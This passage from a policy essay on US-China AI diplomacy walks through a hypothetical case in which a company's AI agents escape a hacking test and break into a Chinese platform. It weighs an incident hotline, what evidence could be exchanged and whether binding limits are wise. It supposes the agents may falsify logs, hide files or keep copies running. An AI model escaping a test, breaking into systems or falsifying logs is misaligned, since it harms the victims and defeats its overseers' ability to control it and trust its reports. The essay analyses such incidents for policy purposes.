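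- Bessent and He discussed a system that would also cover autonomous actions the other country could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats ahead of Washington*, which relays a Reuters report. That would clearly include this case.

The last rule seems the most sensible for a first warning because it doesn't require anyone to know how much damage the agents have done. The officials decide to call.

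The notice goes out at hour eight, when it is 10 a.m. in Beijing. It gives the addresses the agents used, the times they connected and the time the company cut them off. It also states what the company doesn't yet know, names an engineer who can answer questions and says the company will send another message in two hours.

The Chinese duty officer passes the addresses to the platform, whose engineers find them in their own records within minutes and can see that the connections stopped at the stated time. This is good evidence that the notice comes from people who know what the agents did, but it does little to show that the attack was an accident, because an intelligence service attacking deliberately could have supplied the same list and stopped at the same moment.

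By hour ten, the Chinese technical staff have sent their questions:

| Question | Evidence the Americans could give | Why Beijing might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Have all the agents stopped? | Records from the test servers | Copies could be running elsewhere |
| How did they get in? | A description of the flaw they used | The Americans might hold back a second flaw |
| What did they leave behind? | Hashes of files the agents created | Agents that falsify logs may have hidden files too |
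| What were their instructions? | The test instructions, if an outside party received a hash of them before the test | Someone could have given other orders separately |
| Did any U.S. official take part? | Statements from the company and the government | Beijing would have only their word |

The platform would need official approval to send its logs abroad. To avoid waiting for approval, the Americans could send their own records to China, where the platform's engineers would compare them with the logs and report whether they matched. A mismatch might mean that the Americans had edited their records or that the agents had altered the platform's logs. Traffic records from the platform's internet provider could help explain the mismatch if the agents never had access to them.

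The question about officials is the hardest. The company may have been running its test for the classified hacking benchmark that the June executive order created. If so, the full answer is that a government agency asked for the test but nobody ordered the break-in. An American official might be tempted to leave out the agency's request. Beijing would then have good reason to doubt the rest of the notice if it later learned of the request from a newspaper.

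Elmgren and Koh would keep questions of intent out of the channel and send clearly hostile incidents elsewhere. That makes sense when everyone knows whether an incident is hostile. At hour ten in the Hangzhou case, Beijing does not know, and that is what it most wants to find out. A senior American official would therefore have to discuss intent on another line while the engineers exchanged addresses and hashes. The engineers alone could not answer Christopher LaRoche's question of how to show that nobody ordered the attack.

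The notice would also have been more convincing at hour two, before anyone at the platform had noticed anything. By hour eight, Chinese officials could read it as an excuse made after being caught. They may refuse to reply, as they did in 1999. Even if they don't reply, the platform's engineers would still get the addresses they need to block, provided the duty officer passes the message on.

If Beijing does reply, the two sides could spend the following days checking for hidden files and stolen passwords. Xiao says an open model from Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face break-in, so Chinese technology may already have helped an American victim. The platform in Hangzhou would be less likely to let American engineers into its network the morning after an American attack, but the engineers could still explain what to look for.

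Godek and Elmgren's review would come later. The developer would explain how the agents escaped and what it had changed, and Chinese testers might ask to watch the developer repeat the test. Without some evidence that the problem had been fixed, Beijing would have little reason to believe the next similar notice.

### How much to aim for

Everything in the Hangzhou case happens after the agents have broken in. An incident channel can limit the consequences, but it does not make a company test its agents more carefully. This is the best argument for trying to agree on binding limits.

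The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to use the September talks to explore slowing the most advanced AI development. Chris McGuire has also suggested safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. A company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Unlike a voluntary exchange of methods, a limit covering both countries would reduce the pressure to test less.

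But limits would need to be verified, and the methods for verifying most of what matters are not ready. China may also not want limits. Kimmel discusses Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He argues that Beijing might see such a deal as a covert attempt to hold it back, much as it now seems to prefer building up its nuclear forces to negotiating while it is behind. McGuire himself said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

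R Street supports only talks and crisis channels. It worries that the talks will drift towards enforceable limits, as it believes earlier arms talks did. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also has a modest short-term goal, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

Modest talks can fail too. Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to meet and do nothing, such as to look responsible or to get a good line in a summit statement. One way to check whether the talks had substance would be to ask after a year whether testers in either country had changed a test because of something they heard there. Such a change would be small, but talks held only for show would be unlikely to produce it.

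Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The seven former U.S. officials thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel found all thirteen through personal contacts and referrals, so the poll can't show what American experts in general think. But it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing expect less progress than people who have discussed AI safety with Chinese colleagues.

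When Kimmel combined the ratings for feasibility and value, the leading topics included nuclear risk, non-state actors and the danger that models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Bessent and Xiao have each proposed discussing topics close to the last two, so testers could begin work on those before the governments agree on the scope of the talks.

The exchange of methods and the incident channel are the easiest designs to start with, because neither requires a government to open a closed model or hold back its companies. Some of the work, especially common scoring rules and comparisons on open-weight models, would also be useful for a later limit. R Street could fairly see this as the start of the drift it fears. But each government would still have to decide whether to sign a limit, and testers who had worked with the other side could tell their own government which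 parts nobody could check.
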